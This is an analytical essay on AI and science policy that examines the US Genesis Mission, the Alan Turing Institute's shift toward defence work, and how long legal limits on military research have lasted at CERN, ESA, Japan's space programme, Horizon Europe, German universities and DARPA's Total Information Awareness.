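The veterans' challenge covers the risks of suicide, homelessness, frailty and chronic disease, so the list now includes predictions of what will happen in a particular person's life, which none of the February challenges involved. Suicide and homelessness depend on what people do as well as on their bodies, unlike the tumours in the new childhood cancer challenge.

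The challenge expands the partnership between the Energy Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory holds copies of veterans' clinical and genetic data in a secure area with access to its Frontier supercomputer. The partners have trained models on 1.7 trillion tokens of clinical text, and they plan to add data from the health department, which runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. A model trained on clinical notes would learn a good deal about what patients do and what doctors think of it, since the notes record both.

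The most detailed model of people in the Genesis Mission came from health care, not from an intelligence agency. Officials wanted to identify sooner which veterans need help, and they already had the data and the computers. If Homeland Security later proposed a model to predict which travellers are dangerous, it could use the same process. The department's main contribution so far has been a challenge on checking whether software is safe and secure, which concerns code rather than people. It also has a part in detecting biological attacks, for which the system would combine clinical, environmental and open-source information.

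### The 2026 projects

The Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The announcement does not break the projects down by purpose, and its figure for laboratories combines NNSA's with the civilian ones. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on designing, building and running nuclear power plants.

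In October the department added 12 larger projects worth $159 million and six smaller ones, for a total that it gives as 297. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the larger ones. At least nine of the 12 are about physical science, engineering or biology:

- running a fusion machine
- the structure of RNA
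- the forces inside atomic nuclei
- geothermal energy
- separating rare-earth elements
- designing enzymes
- microchips for extreme conditions
- operating particle accelerators
- correcting errors in quantum computers.

None of these subjects requires a model of people, though the AI tools might contain one. Fermilab leads the microchip project. The chips should survive in space and under intense radiation, which would suit a particle detector, a satellite or a warhead. The project is therefore dual use, although Fermilab does almost no defence work.

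The awards are good evidence that the Genesis Mission pays for a great deal of ordinary science, but they reveal little about its security work, because NNSA is unlikely to put classified weapons projects through an open competition that universities mostly win. The budget suggests a larger role for security. IFP reports that the 2025 law provided $150 million for civilian AI for science and $115 million for NNSA, so the weapons agency received 43 per cent of that money. However, IFP found that most of the programme's money came from the department's regular budget.

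That has caused a dispute about whether the programme takes money from other research. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, described his vision of an "Internet of Science" and disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil has an obvious interest in defending the programme, but paying for new work from an existing budget does not prove that other research lost money. If other research did lose money, scientists would have a strong reason to describe their work as part of one of the 33 challenges, whatever those challenges became.

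### Security was there from the start

The four-question test gives a fairly clear result for the weapons work. The founding document named security, the president made the decision, and the order and the lists of challenges are public. Most of the work does not need human models. The Energy Department can therefore correctly reply to its critics that weapons work is not mission creep, because security was a purpose from the start.

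The same test gives a less clear result for the veterans' challenge. The order did not mention suicide or homelessness, but it let agencies propose new subjects, and officials announced this one at a public summit. That makes the challenge closer to redirection than to creep. Congress could have objected, and it has some control through the budget. A House committee left out the $1.2 billion that the president had requested for a new office of AI and quantum computing, which would have supported the mission. But that decision concerned the amount of spending and did not specify which uses the department should avoid.

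History also supports the department's reply. In 2024, under President Biden, it proposed a programme called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, which, according to IFP, never got beyond the planning stage. The name already combined science and security, so the combination did not originate with Trump. The department probably combines them because it has long done both kinds of work and can request money for both at once. Both programmes had security in their plans from the beginning, so they are not separate examples of science turning into security work.

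But this reply also means that there was no domain restriction to break. The case for a public sponsor was that a government, with no customers to please, could confine its AI to science. The American government could have done so in November 2025, when it had the laboratories, the data and six suitable domains, but it wrote an order that excludes nothing. The Genesis Mission is therefore evidence that a sponsor may never set such limits, though it is weak evidence about whether sponsors keep the limits they do set.

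Because the first section of the Genesis Mission order lists "strengthen national security" as a purpose, later expansion is harder to criticise. That phrase could cover a system that predicts which visa holders will overstay. An agency would need to propose the system as a challenge, supply the records and get it onto the list. Officials could then defend it, like the weapons work, by citing the order's first section.

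A defender of the Mission could answer that what the laboratories do matters more than the absence of a rule, and that 18 of the first 26 challenges were not about people. This is reasonable, and it suggests that restricting the custom scientific models in February would have meant giving up little. NNSA could have kept its work on warhead materials and nuclear forensics. By July, the same restriction would have excluded the veterans' challenge, and anyone proposing it would have had to argue against a suicide prevention programme.

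## How the Alan Turing Institute was turned toward defence

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, began with a more academic purpose than the Genesis Mission, which had a security purpose from the start. David Cameron's government set up the Institute in 2015 to work on data science, and it added AI two years later. In July 2025 a minister told it to put defence first, and it largely did so over the following year.

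### An independent charity that lives on public money

The Alan Turing Institute is legally a charity. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) gives its object as furthering education for the public benefit "in the fields of data sciences". The institute's members are five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body. A board of trustees sets the institute's direction, and no minister sits on it. The members used to appoint trustees, but under a new constitution adopted in February 2024 they can only propose candidates for the board to choose from. An EPSRC director advises the board but is not a trustee.

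The institute was much less independent financially. Its income in the year to March 2025 was £49.0 million. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists £24.2 million of this as government grants and £12.9 million as government contracts, together about three-quarters of the total. EPSRC provided £17.8 million for core operating costs, the first year's share of a £100 million grant that runs to March 2029 and includes a review at the halfway point.

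Government contracts had been growing for years before the minister intervened, from 8 per cent of the institute's income in the year to March 2021 to 26 per cent four years later. Most of this money probably came from defence and security partners, which include the Ministry of Defence, the domestic security service MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, since the subsidiary that receives their payments earned £14.4 million in the latest year. This growth is closer to mission creep than anything that happened after July 2025, although the institute published the figures in its accounts. The charity never had to amend its charitable object, because almost any research that uses data counts as data science.

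Some of the earlier security work concerned people's judgement. The Cabinet Office's *Alan Turing Institute* describes a 2024 report on AI in intelligence analysis by the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation had commissioned the report, which said AI could find patterns that analysts would miss but warned that it could also add to the uncertainty in their assessments.

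Other human-facing work had nothing to do with defence. Researchers at the institute studied the ethics of AI and how romance scammers use it. In spring 2025 the government commissioned a six-week project on small language models, and the team trained one to answer health questions from a user's symptoms and medical history. The model has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can run on a laptop. The team used a technique called budget forcing, which keeps the model from ending its reasoning too early or drifting into irrelevant detail. According to the institute, the model performed about as well on this task as the best large models. The project clearly involves human models, and the government commissioned it before any minister mentioned a pivot to defence.

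### The project closures came before the letter

In April 2024 an independent panel published its review of the institute's first five years. The panel saw clear value in a national institute and recommended sustained core funding, with conditions about governance, according to *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, which includes EPSRC. The institute's new strategy, Turing 2.0, concentrated on health, the environment, and defence and national security.

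Managers then reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. Jean Innes, the chief executive, wrote that this did not reflect on the quality of the work. The institute had learned that it needed fewer, larger projects, and EPSRC's conditions required a new direction. At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership.

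The annual report places the 78 decisions in the year to March 2025, before the minister's letter of July 2025. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributes them to that letter, but the institute's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had already said in an April 2025 interview that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. The cuts are therefore weak evidence of a turn to defence, though they do show that the main funder could already shape the research programme through the conditions on its grant.

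### The letter and the reply

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, soon after Britain committed to the new NATO spending target. Kyle wanted the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI that Britain controls itself. He also wanted executives with a relevant background. Work outside defence "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

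BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that Kyle acknowledged in the letter that the institute was independent, but said its reliance on public funding made value for money imperative. He wrote that the institute should keep the money it needed to carry out its reforms, but that the government might review the longer-term funding arrangement the following year.

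In the letter, Kyle also offered that the government would maintain research funding from national security and defence for three years, place more defence and security staff inside the institute and supply it with new research problems. By promising defence funding while putting core funding in doubt, he gave the trustees a financial reason to move toward defence even if they had no view on the policy.

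Innes and Gurr agreed within about six weeks to step up the institute's defence work. Their reply of 15 August, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), called it "our duty" to use the institute's abilities to protect the country. They said work on health and the environment would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Employees had alleged that Kyle threatened to withdraw funding. Whistleblowers also complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator, accusing the leadership of misusing public funds and failing to deliver on the charity's mission.

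Innes announced on 4 September that she was leaving. Kyle moved to another department in a reshuffle that month, but his policy remained in place. According to Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift*, the board wanted the next chief executive to deepen the institute's work with defence and security partners. The job eventually went to George Williamson, who came from a national security background.

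Ministers continued to describe the institute as independent. On 16 September Lord Vallance told a member of the House of Lords that it was responsible for handling its own staff's complaints. Two days later he wrote, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), that the government was working with the institute to deliver the secretary of state's vision. Both statements can be true, since a charity may choose to do what its funder wants, but they show that the independence ministers described was limited.

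In October the institute announced a programme to protect power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure from cyber attack. It also asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise it on serving the government's defence and intelligence ambitions. A peer asked what the government was doing to ensure the cyber programme did not take money from research outside defence. Baroness Lloyd replied, in an answer also on Parallel Parliament, that defence was one of three themes in the institute's strategy and that the government welcomed the chair's commitment to "doubling down" on it. She did not mention any safeguard for that other research.

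### From three themes to one mission

The halfway review of the grant followed in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports clear evidence of scientific excellence but calls value for money and alignment with national strategy unsatisfactory. The panel recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". It also wanted the institute to bring back outside scientific advice and to agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money. UKRI would help the new chief executive write a plan by September, and independent assessors would then judge it.

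Two years earlier, defence had been one of three themes under the same £100 million grant. The panel was independent and may have reached its view without considering Kyle's letter. But UKRI had asked whether the institute was making the strategic contribution expected of it, and ministers had already announced what they expected. In November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" toward better value for the taxpayer.

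### Language models for classified settings

The new portfolio includes more than cyber defence. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, a job advertisement of 23 October 2026, describes a research leader who will oversee the whole process of building language models. This includes collecting data, training medium-sized models, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good outputs) and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). The team will also build agents and adapt models to run on devices with limited computing power.

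The successful candidate will apply this research to real operational problems, including in "secure, classified or otherwise sensitive environments where required". The advertisement names no classified project, so it is evidence of what the institute is preparing to do, not of what it has built. The role also involves redirecting the group's expertise as "national priorities evolve", so the institute is recruiting people on the understanding that the purpose of their work may change again.

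Williamson made a good argument for such models when he told the Guardian that Britain should not depend on foreign AI that it cannot check and that another country could switch off. UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI* adds that Washington had temporarily blocked the release of Anthropic's latest models abroad that June. A model under British control would reduce this dependence, and the institute also wants to use its models to study safety and how models work internally. British control would change who can inspect and redirect a language model, but a model trained on human writing learns about people, whoever owns it.

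A smaller project connects defence and human judgement in a different way. *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*, from the defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, describes a two-year, £1.25 million programme, led from the institute, that will recommend which data an intelligence analyst should examine first and what to collect next. The researchers want its advice to be explainable and intend it to support analysts, not replace them. But a system that chooses what its users see can still influence their conclusions. Kumar and Garrabrant had a similar worry, although a ranking system need not model the analyst in any detail.

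The cyber work has much less to do with modelling people. One tool, Smoke and Mirrors, imitates an industrial control system, such as one that runs a water station. Engineers put a suspicious file into it, and the imitation deceives any malware into behaving as though it had reached the real equipment. The tool then reports what the malware tried to do.

Human-facing civilian work has also continued. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta* reports on fellows who will build AI for public services, and the minister responsible mentioned health care and the police. But managers reportedly told staff in September 2025 that ministers were not interested in the institute's work on digital society and policy, which includes much of its research on how AI affects people. The redirection therefore favoured uses that the government wanted, some of which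 need models of people, rather than simply replacing physical science with the study of people.

### Why independence did not protect the research agenda

No law obliged the trustees to accept Kyle's priorities, and they had a signed grant with more than three years to run. But if they had lost the institute's core grant, they would have had to shrink it drastically or close it. The institute had spent £9.2 million more than it earned in the previous year, and its free reserves of £11.1 million would have covered about seven months of operating costs. Research partnerships, including those with companies and foundations, brought in £9.5 million, less than a fifth of its income.

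The government could therefore change the institute's priorities without amending its charter, replacing its trustees or passing a law. Kyle only had to raise doubts about future funding. Outsiders cannot tell how much the funding mattered, because Innes and Gurr may sincerely have agreed with him. A funder with this much power rarely has to cut funding to get its way, which also makes its influence hard to document.

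Kyle had a serious case, however. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reports that the Centre for British Progress wanted a complete overhaul of the institute's leadership and governance. Other critics said the institute had failed to prepare the government for major advances in AI, and Innes herself thought it had spread its efforts too widely. Ministers also answer to voters for how they spend public money. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), a spokesperson for Kyle's former department argued that it was fair for the government to have some input into a body so reliant on it.

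Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, accepted that some defence work would be welcome. But he called making it almost the institute's only work a "perversion" of the original mission. He also suspected that the pivot was cover for a failure to deal with bad management. The desire for a more focused institute does not by itself explain the choice of defence, since a government could have asked it to focus on weather or medicine instead.

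Research outside defence survived. The institute still lists the environment, sustainability and fundamental research among its areas. It supported Aardvark, a University of Cambridge weather system that runs on a desktop computer and forecasts up to ten days ahead, and it is developing another system, FastNet, with the Met Office, Britain's weather service. This kind of forecasting doesn't require modelling people. Williamson regards climate as part of national security, which may help to protect the work but also makes its funding depend on that description. Health research is less secure. Health was one of the institute's three themes in 2024, when it was building digital copies of patients' hearts, but neither the job advertisement nor London Tech Week's entry on the institute, *The Alan Turing Institute*, lists it as a main area.

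The institute was never restricted to physical science, so Kyle did not breach a domain restriction. Before he wrote to it, it had already worked with intelligence agencies and built a language model for health questions. The case shows that a sponsor can redirect a legally independent research body in about a year. For the second premise, it is one clear example of a public research body taking on more security work, some of it involving people, though the institute already did security work and work involving people. A charter confined to physical science would have given the trustees better grounds to refuse, but it would not have replaced the £19 million that EPSRC was due to pay them that year.

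## Legal limits on public research and how long they held

The third premise of the argument against public sponsorship is that sponsors can lift the limits they set, and do so when their priorities change. The Genesis Mission and the Alan Turing Institute are poor tests of this because neither had a rule against security work that its sponsor could lift, but several other public programmes did. Most of these rules exclude military work and do not mention models of people, so a programme could obey them and still build a chatbot. They are useful mainly as evidence of how long governments keep a promise about the purpose of research once it becomes inconvenient.

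### CERN's treaty

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has kept its limit the longest. It was founded by twelve European states, several of which had fought each other in the Second World War. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. The treaty entered into force on 29 September 1954, and both provisions still apply.

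Every member state has to accept an amendment to CERN's convention in writing before it takes effect, and CERN now has 25 members. Governments have agreed on such changes before. To make room for a second laboratory with a much larger accelerator, they rewrote parts of the article that contains the military exclusion, but left the exclusion itself unchanged. That revision took effect on 17 January 1971.

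The treaty also confines CERN to research on high-energy particles and international cooperation in nuclear research, which is close to a domain restriction. A new programme needs the votes of two-thirds of all members. Staff may not take instructions from any government. If CERN's council cannot settle a dispute between two members about what the treaty means, they must take it to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another procedure.

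*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) includes John Ellis's account of how CERN applies its exclusion of military work. Ellis, a theoretical physicist who worked there for decades, once accompanied a director-general on a visit to a possible partner abroad, and the meeting ended after the hosts mentioned that they worked on military lasers. CERN turned down another institute after discovering that it worked on ballistic missiles. Some of CERN's partners have military groups, but a fence across the campus separates them from their civilian colleagues, and only the civilians may work with CERN.

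Ellis, who supports the rule and was not auditing it, admits that CERN would find it hard to check whether all of its roughly 12,000 outside researchers follow it. The rule covers only CERN's own work. Armies use the World Wide Web, which a CERN scientist invented in 1989, and can read CERN's published papers on magnets and detectors.

The treaty has not kept politics out of the laboratory either. CERN's council let its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes lapse in 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine. But scientists still expect CERN to honour the military exclusion. More than 1,000 cited it in a petition that asked CERN to take action over Israel's war in Gaza, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

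CERN has refused military work for seventy years, and its published principles for using AI on its site extend that rule by allowing only non-military purposes. The principles also cover drafting documents, translation and coding assistance, which are normally jobs for large language models. CERN can therefore still use AI that has learned from human writing, because nobody wrote its treaty with such models in mind.

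### "Exclusively peaceful purposes" at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) has a treaty similar to CERN's but a very different history. Ten founding states signed the treaty on 30 May 1975, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*, and it entered into force on 30 October 1980 (ESA, 2022). Article II, in ESA's published text, gives the agency's purpose as promoting European cooperation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". As at CERN, an amendment takes effect only if every member state accepts it.

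In November 2001 Romano Prodi, then president of the European Commission, invited the European Space Agency (ESA) to pay more attention to security. ESA's director general, Antonio Rodotà, agreed to look at how space technology could serve the European Union's foreign and security policy, but ruled out any part in a military programme because he understood ESA's convention to exclude all military activity. Finabel (2024), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, recounts this exchange and describes how this interpretation then loosened. Jean-Pol Poncelet, a former Belgian defence minister, argued that the founders had chosen the convention's wording for the Cold War and that its meaning had since changed.

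ESA did not publicise the change. Klimburg-Witjes, a scholar at the University of Vienna, writes that for a long time readers had to look very carefully to find any mention of security in ESA's documents. When the agency began working with the EU on Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, it played down the military components and stressed environmental protection and science.

As late as 2019, ESA's director general, Johann-Dietrich Wörner, told a conference in Helsinki that "we are not working on any military project at all". He said he would normally agree that defence is peaceful, but ESA did no military work because its member states had "a rather radical interpretation" of what counts as peaceful, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

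His successor, Josef Aschbacher, took the opposite position in October 2025, shortly before asking governments for about €1 billion toward military-grade reconnaissance satellites. *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan* (Posaner, 2025) reports Aschbacher as saying that the convention needed no amendment because member states now interpreted "peaceful purposes" to cover defence. He thought the best proof was that they had asked him to propose the programme.

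Ministers approved ESA's space security programme in Bremen at the end of November 2025. ESA (2025) announced a mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called this a historic change. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025) puts the plan at €1.35 billion over three years, about 6 per cent of the €22.3 billion ministers committed to the agency overall. In a speech that October, ESA's director general said the programme would provide intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, along with navigation and secure communications. The satellites are meant to send back very detailed images less than 30 minutes apart. This is enough to follow vehicles, which does not require modelling the people in them.

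In January 2026, ESA created a directorate whose tasks include security and defence. In April it signed an agreement with the European Defence Agency, an EU body, to study what security and defence users will need from Earth observation up to 2040 and beyond, according to The Brussels Times' *ESA, EDA join forces to boost Europe’s Earth observation capabilities* (2026).

ESA now denies that its position has changed. It told Parsonson, in *Europe in Space*, that the agency and its members had "consistently" followed international law in reading the clause as a ban on aggressive activities only. That is hard to reconcile with what Rodotà and Wörner said. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer Parsonson interviewed, gives a more plausible account. She says ESA stayed out of security and defence in its early years but has accepted some work in both for at least 20 years. If she is right, ESA's practice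 changed well before its directors were willing to say so.

Every government kept its veto over changes to the wording of Article II, but a majority could in practice decide what the article allowed. Under Article XI of the convention, a majority of all member states can accept an optional programme, and any state can declare itself not interested and pay nothing. A state that thought the programme breached Article II could demand arbitration, but it would be starting a dispute with its neighbours over something it did not have to pay for.

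### Japan's space law

Japan's limit came from its parliament, the Diet. On 9 May 1969, while the Diet was setting up a national space development agency, the House of Representatives resolved that Japan would develop and use space only for peaceful purposes. The resolution was a political commitment with no legal force, but the new agency's statute contained the same limit. In June the upper house repeated the limit and added a principle of openness. The government of the day understood "peaceful" to mean non-military, which was stricter than the American reading of the word as non-aggressive.

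Later governments interpreted the law more loosely before anyone changed it. In 1985 the cabinet decided that the armed forces could use any type of satellite already in general civilian use, such as those that relayed telephone calls. In August 1998 a North Korean missile flew over Japan, and within months the government decided to build its own reconnaissance satellites. It launched the first two in March 2003 and described them as useful for dealing with disasters as well as for intelligence.

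Japan's Basic Space Law, promulgated on 28 May 2008 and in force from 27 August, explicitly made national security one of the purposes of the country's space activities. It also requires those activities to follow international treaties and the pacifism of the constitution. The governing parties and the largest opposition party sponsored the bill together.

The space agency's own statute took longer to change. JAXA, which the government formed in 2003 by merging the 1969 agency with two other bodies, had inherited the limit to peaceful purposes. Its statute still contained that limit in 2010, although the old policy no longer applied. In June 2012 the Diet replaced the wording with a reference to the 2008 law's principle of peaceful use. The Defence Ministry's first communications satellite of its own went into orbit in January 2017.

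The strict reading therefore lasted 16 years, the general policy 39 years, and the wording in the agency's statute 43 years. A simple majority in the Diet could have ended the policy at any time, so a limit can last for decades even when no foreign government can veto its removal. For much of that period, though, American forces provided most of the satellite intelligence that Japan's defence relied on, which made the limit easier to keep.

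Japanese scientists made a separate promise that has lasted longer. The Science Council of Japan pledged in 1950 never to do research for war, made a similar pledge in 1967 and reaffirmed both in 2017. The government bypassed these pledges in 2015, when the Defence Ministry began funding university research directly for the first time, as Tatsujiro Suzuki recounts in the collection by Altmann and colleagues. The council criticised the scheme but has no power to stop a university from applying. As at the Turing Institute, the sponsor could use funding without changing any rule.

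### Horizon Europe's civil-only rule

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a more precise limit. Article 7 of its founding regulation requires the research it funds to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The regulation for its predecessor, Horizon 2020, used the same phrase, so the rule has applied since 2014. The EU still funds military research through a separate budget, the European Defence Fund.

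The rule applies to the aim of the research, not to the participants' other work. Agustin Sabio-Vera, a Spanish physicist, notes in the collection by Altmann and colleagues that Spanish universities have taken part in EU-funded projects with Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes weapons.

The European Parliament and a weighted majority of member states can amend Horizon Europe's rules, so no single country has a veto. Legislators must also write a new regulation every seven years, so the civil-only rule will expire with the programme at the end of 2027 unless they renew it. In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper whose options included dropping the rule in parts of the next programme, and in July 2025 it proposed a successor programme that would allow dual-use research.

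Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme* reports that research ministers meeting on 30 September 2025 wanted to admit some dual-use projects to the current programme too, rather than wait until 2028. They wanted conditions that would limit the projects' number and scope.

The term "dual use" has confused the negotiations over future programmes. CESAER (2026), an association of technical universities, complained in March that policymakers were using it for legal compliance, funding strategy, ethical evaluation and governance all at once. This matters because an official can judge from an application whether its aim is civil, but much of science is dual use whatever its aim, so a test of dual use would exclude very little.

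### Civil clauses at German universities

A civil clause is a commitment by a university or research institute to work only for civil and peaceful purposes. The occupying powers imposed the first one in Germany in 1946, when they banned military research at the newly opened Technical University of Berlin because its predecessor had helped to develop the V2 rockets that hit London and Antwerp. The university's senate reaffirmed the commitment in 1991. Altmann and colleagues count more than 70 German institutions with such clauses. Staff and students adopted many of them after long debates.

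An institution can usually drop its own civil clause, but the state governments that fund German universities have also intervened. North Rhine-Westphalia put a civil clause into its university law in 2014 and removed the obligation five years later, in 2019, after an election had brought a different coalition to power.

Bavaria went much further in July 2024, when its parliament passed a law to support the armed forces. The law pushes universities to cooperate with the military and forbids them to restrict their research to civil use, even if all their staff and students want that limit. The state, which sponsors the research, had never set such a limit itself.

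A joint committee of Germany's main research funding body and its national academy of sciences has warned that some civil clauses may conflict with the constitution's guarantee of freedom of research. For example, a professor who wants to work on radar for the air force could argue that the clause infringes that freedom. Supporters of civil clauses, by contrast, see them as protecting science from the state.

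Particle physicists in Hamburg are having a similar argument, although the law has not changed. In June 2024 the directors of DESY, an accelerator laboratory whose guiding principles commit it to peaceful research, opened a discussion about whether to allow military work. Opponents quickly started a petition. Ellis warned that CERN could continue to work with DESY only if a fence divided its campus.

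From the 1990s, Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, in effect banned public money for military research at civil institutions. In 2018 a minister issued guidelines that allowed such funding as long as it did not support offensive weapons, and the region has since relaxed them further.

### Total Information Awareness

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness (TIA) in 2002 to find terrorists by searching records of travel, payments, communications and other everyday activities for patterns that might precede an attack. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, ran the office in charge. TIA was a military project from the start, not a science programme that changed purpose, but it is relevant here because Congress banned a single application, which depended on models of people.

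Newspapers attacked the project that autumn, and members of both parties in Congress opposed it. In February 2003 Congress restricted its funding and demanded a report. DARPA delivered the report in May and changed the first word of the project's name from "Total" to "Terrorism". But the defence spending law that President Bush signed on 30 September 2003 barred the project from receiving money under that law or any other.

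The same section made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which were described in a classified annex and funded from the intelligence budget. Officials could deploy these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence activities conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. In a separate report, the legislators who negotiated the bill closed Poindexter's office but let DARPA keep a few of its projects, including software for processing foreign speech and text.

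In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two of TIA's most important components had moved to a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The prototype that tied the system's tools together had been renamed Basketball, and the software to help analysts anticipate attacks had been renamed Topsail. Earlier that month Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the opposition to TIA, had asked intelligence officials at a public hearing whether parts of it had moved to other agencies. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they did not know, and Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, asked to answer in closed session.

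The transferred work may have complied with the exception Congress wrote, so the transfer does not prove that anyone broke the law. The ban probably did prevent the Pentagon from openly building a system to search Americans' records. But it named a programme whose components could continue after the programme ended, and the public could not check whether they stayed within the exception. Critics of TIA had mostly objected to what it would do, which a new name did not change.

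### Reasons for lifting a limit

The threats to Europe and Japan changed after these limits were written. ESA's founders signed their convention when the United States guaranteed Western Europe's defence and very few countries had satellites. By 2025 Russia had been fighting in Ukraine for more than three years, and European governments were less sure of American help. Parsonson regrets what defence work may do to ESA's scientific exploration but calls the agency's new reading of the clause understandable. In Japan, a missile flying over the country was stronger evidence of danger than legislators had in 1969.

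Keeping civil and military research apart also costs money, because each side needs its own laboratories, equipment and staff. Discoveries on one side reach the other late or never. In 2024, a commission of experts that advises the German government recommended that the government reconsider the strict separation and end it where appropriate, so that each side could benefit from the other's results. The expense is greatest where only one institution has the necessary skills. ESA, for example, has no European equivalent in size and technical ability. The French and German space agencies answer to their own governments, and the EU's space agency depends on ESA to implement its main programmes.

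There is also a democratic argument against permanent limits. Voters in 2025 never agreed to what ministers decided in 1975, and they could not correct a mistake if no later government could lift the limit. The argument applies to domain restriction as much as to defence.

Opponents reply that mixing civil and military work has its own drawbacks. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, points out that Russia paid about 27 per cent of the construction cost of a giant X-ray laser in Hamburg, and argues that foreign governments will not make such contributions to a laboratory that does military research. Secrecy would also keep out visiting scientists, and some of DESY's staff joined because the work was strictly civilian.

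Defence work may also draw money away from science. At the Bremen meeting, governments pledged €167 million for the Earth observation part of ESA's new security programme, more than the €100 million requested. They pledged just over €2.9 billion for human and robotic exploration, less than the €3.7 billion ESA had hoped for. The contrast is suggestive, but exploration still received more than the €2.7 billion of the previous three years, although the increase did not keep up with inflation. Governments might also have been just as cautious about Mars without the security programme.

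Both sets of arguments would probably be stronger for AI than for satellites. To keep a powerful scientific model separate, a government would have to buy or build a second system for its analysts and benefits offices, and pay for staff and computers twice. It would be under most pressure to combine the two systems when a rival seemed to be ahead, which is also when safety researchers would most want them kept apart.

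### What goes with a lasting limit

The table compares the main cases. The military-value column contains judgements of how useful the research is to armed forces or intelligence agencies.

| Limit | Who could lift it | Duty to publish | Military value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN: no military work | All member states together | All results | Low | In force since 1954 |
| ESA: peaceful purposes only | All members for the text, a majority for each programme | Scientific results | High | In the treaty since 1980, openly read to allow defence by 2025 |
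| Japan: peaceful purposes only | A majority in the Diet | A principle of openness | High | Adopted in 1969, loosened in 1985, replaced in 2008 and 2012 |
| Horizon Europe: civil focus | European Parliament and a weighted majority of states | Open access to papers | Mixed | In force since 2014, due to expire after 2027 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia: civil clause | A majority in the state parliament | None in the clause | Mixed | Adopted in 2014, repealed in 2019 |
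| TIA: no funding | A majority in Congress, with the president | None, and partly secret | High | Banned in 2003 with an exception, components reportedly continued |

Amending either CERN's or ESA's treaty requires every member's consent, but only CERN's exclusion of military work has kept its original meaning. The veto alone therefore does not explain CERN's record. The wording probably accounts for part of the difference. It is hard to argue that a missile guidance project has no concern with military requirements, whereas "peaceful" already had a looser meaning in international law that ESA could adopt. The same word also lost its original meaning in Japan. Horizon Europe's phrase is much clearer, so the Commission has had to propose new legislation to admit dual-use research.

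A duty to publish should help legal limits hold, since it makes breaches easier to notice and most military sponsors will take their work elsewhere if they cannot have secrecy. CERN has the broadest duty to publish and the best record. ESA has to publish only scientific results, and its treaty treats inventions and technical data separately, so it can build a reconnaissance system without publishing the design. After TIA, Congress put the description of what it still allowed in a classified annex. Limits held better in these cases where the duty to publish was broader, but the causation could also run the other way, because states find it easy to promise openness about research they have no reason to hide.

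CERN has probably stayed out of defence work mainly because particle physics has little military value. Fermilab, which also studies particles, does almost no defence work, although no treaty forbids it and no foreign government can veto it. The law may therefore have prevented little at CERN, because armies had not tried very hard to get involved.

CERN is weak evidence that a similar treaty would keep science-only AI limited to science. Its treaty limit has lasted seventy years, but few people wanted to break it. Governments very much wanted to use satellites, and the limits on those loosened or failed. AI that can design materials and write its own software is more like a satellite than a particle collider, because governments would want to use it beyond science.

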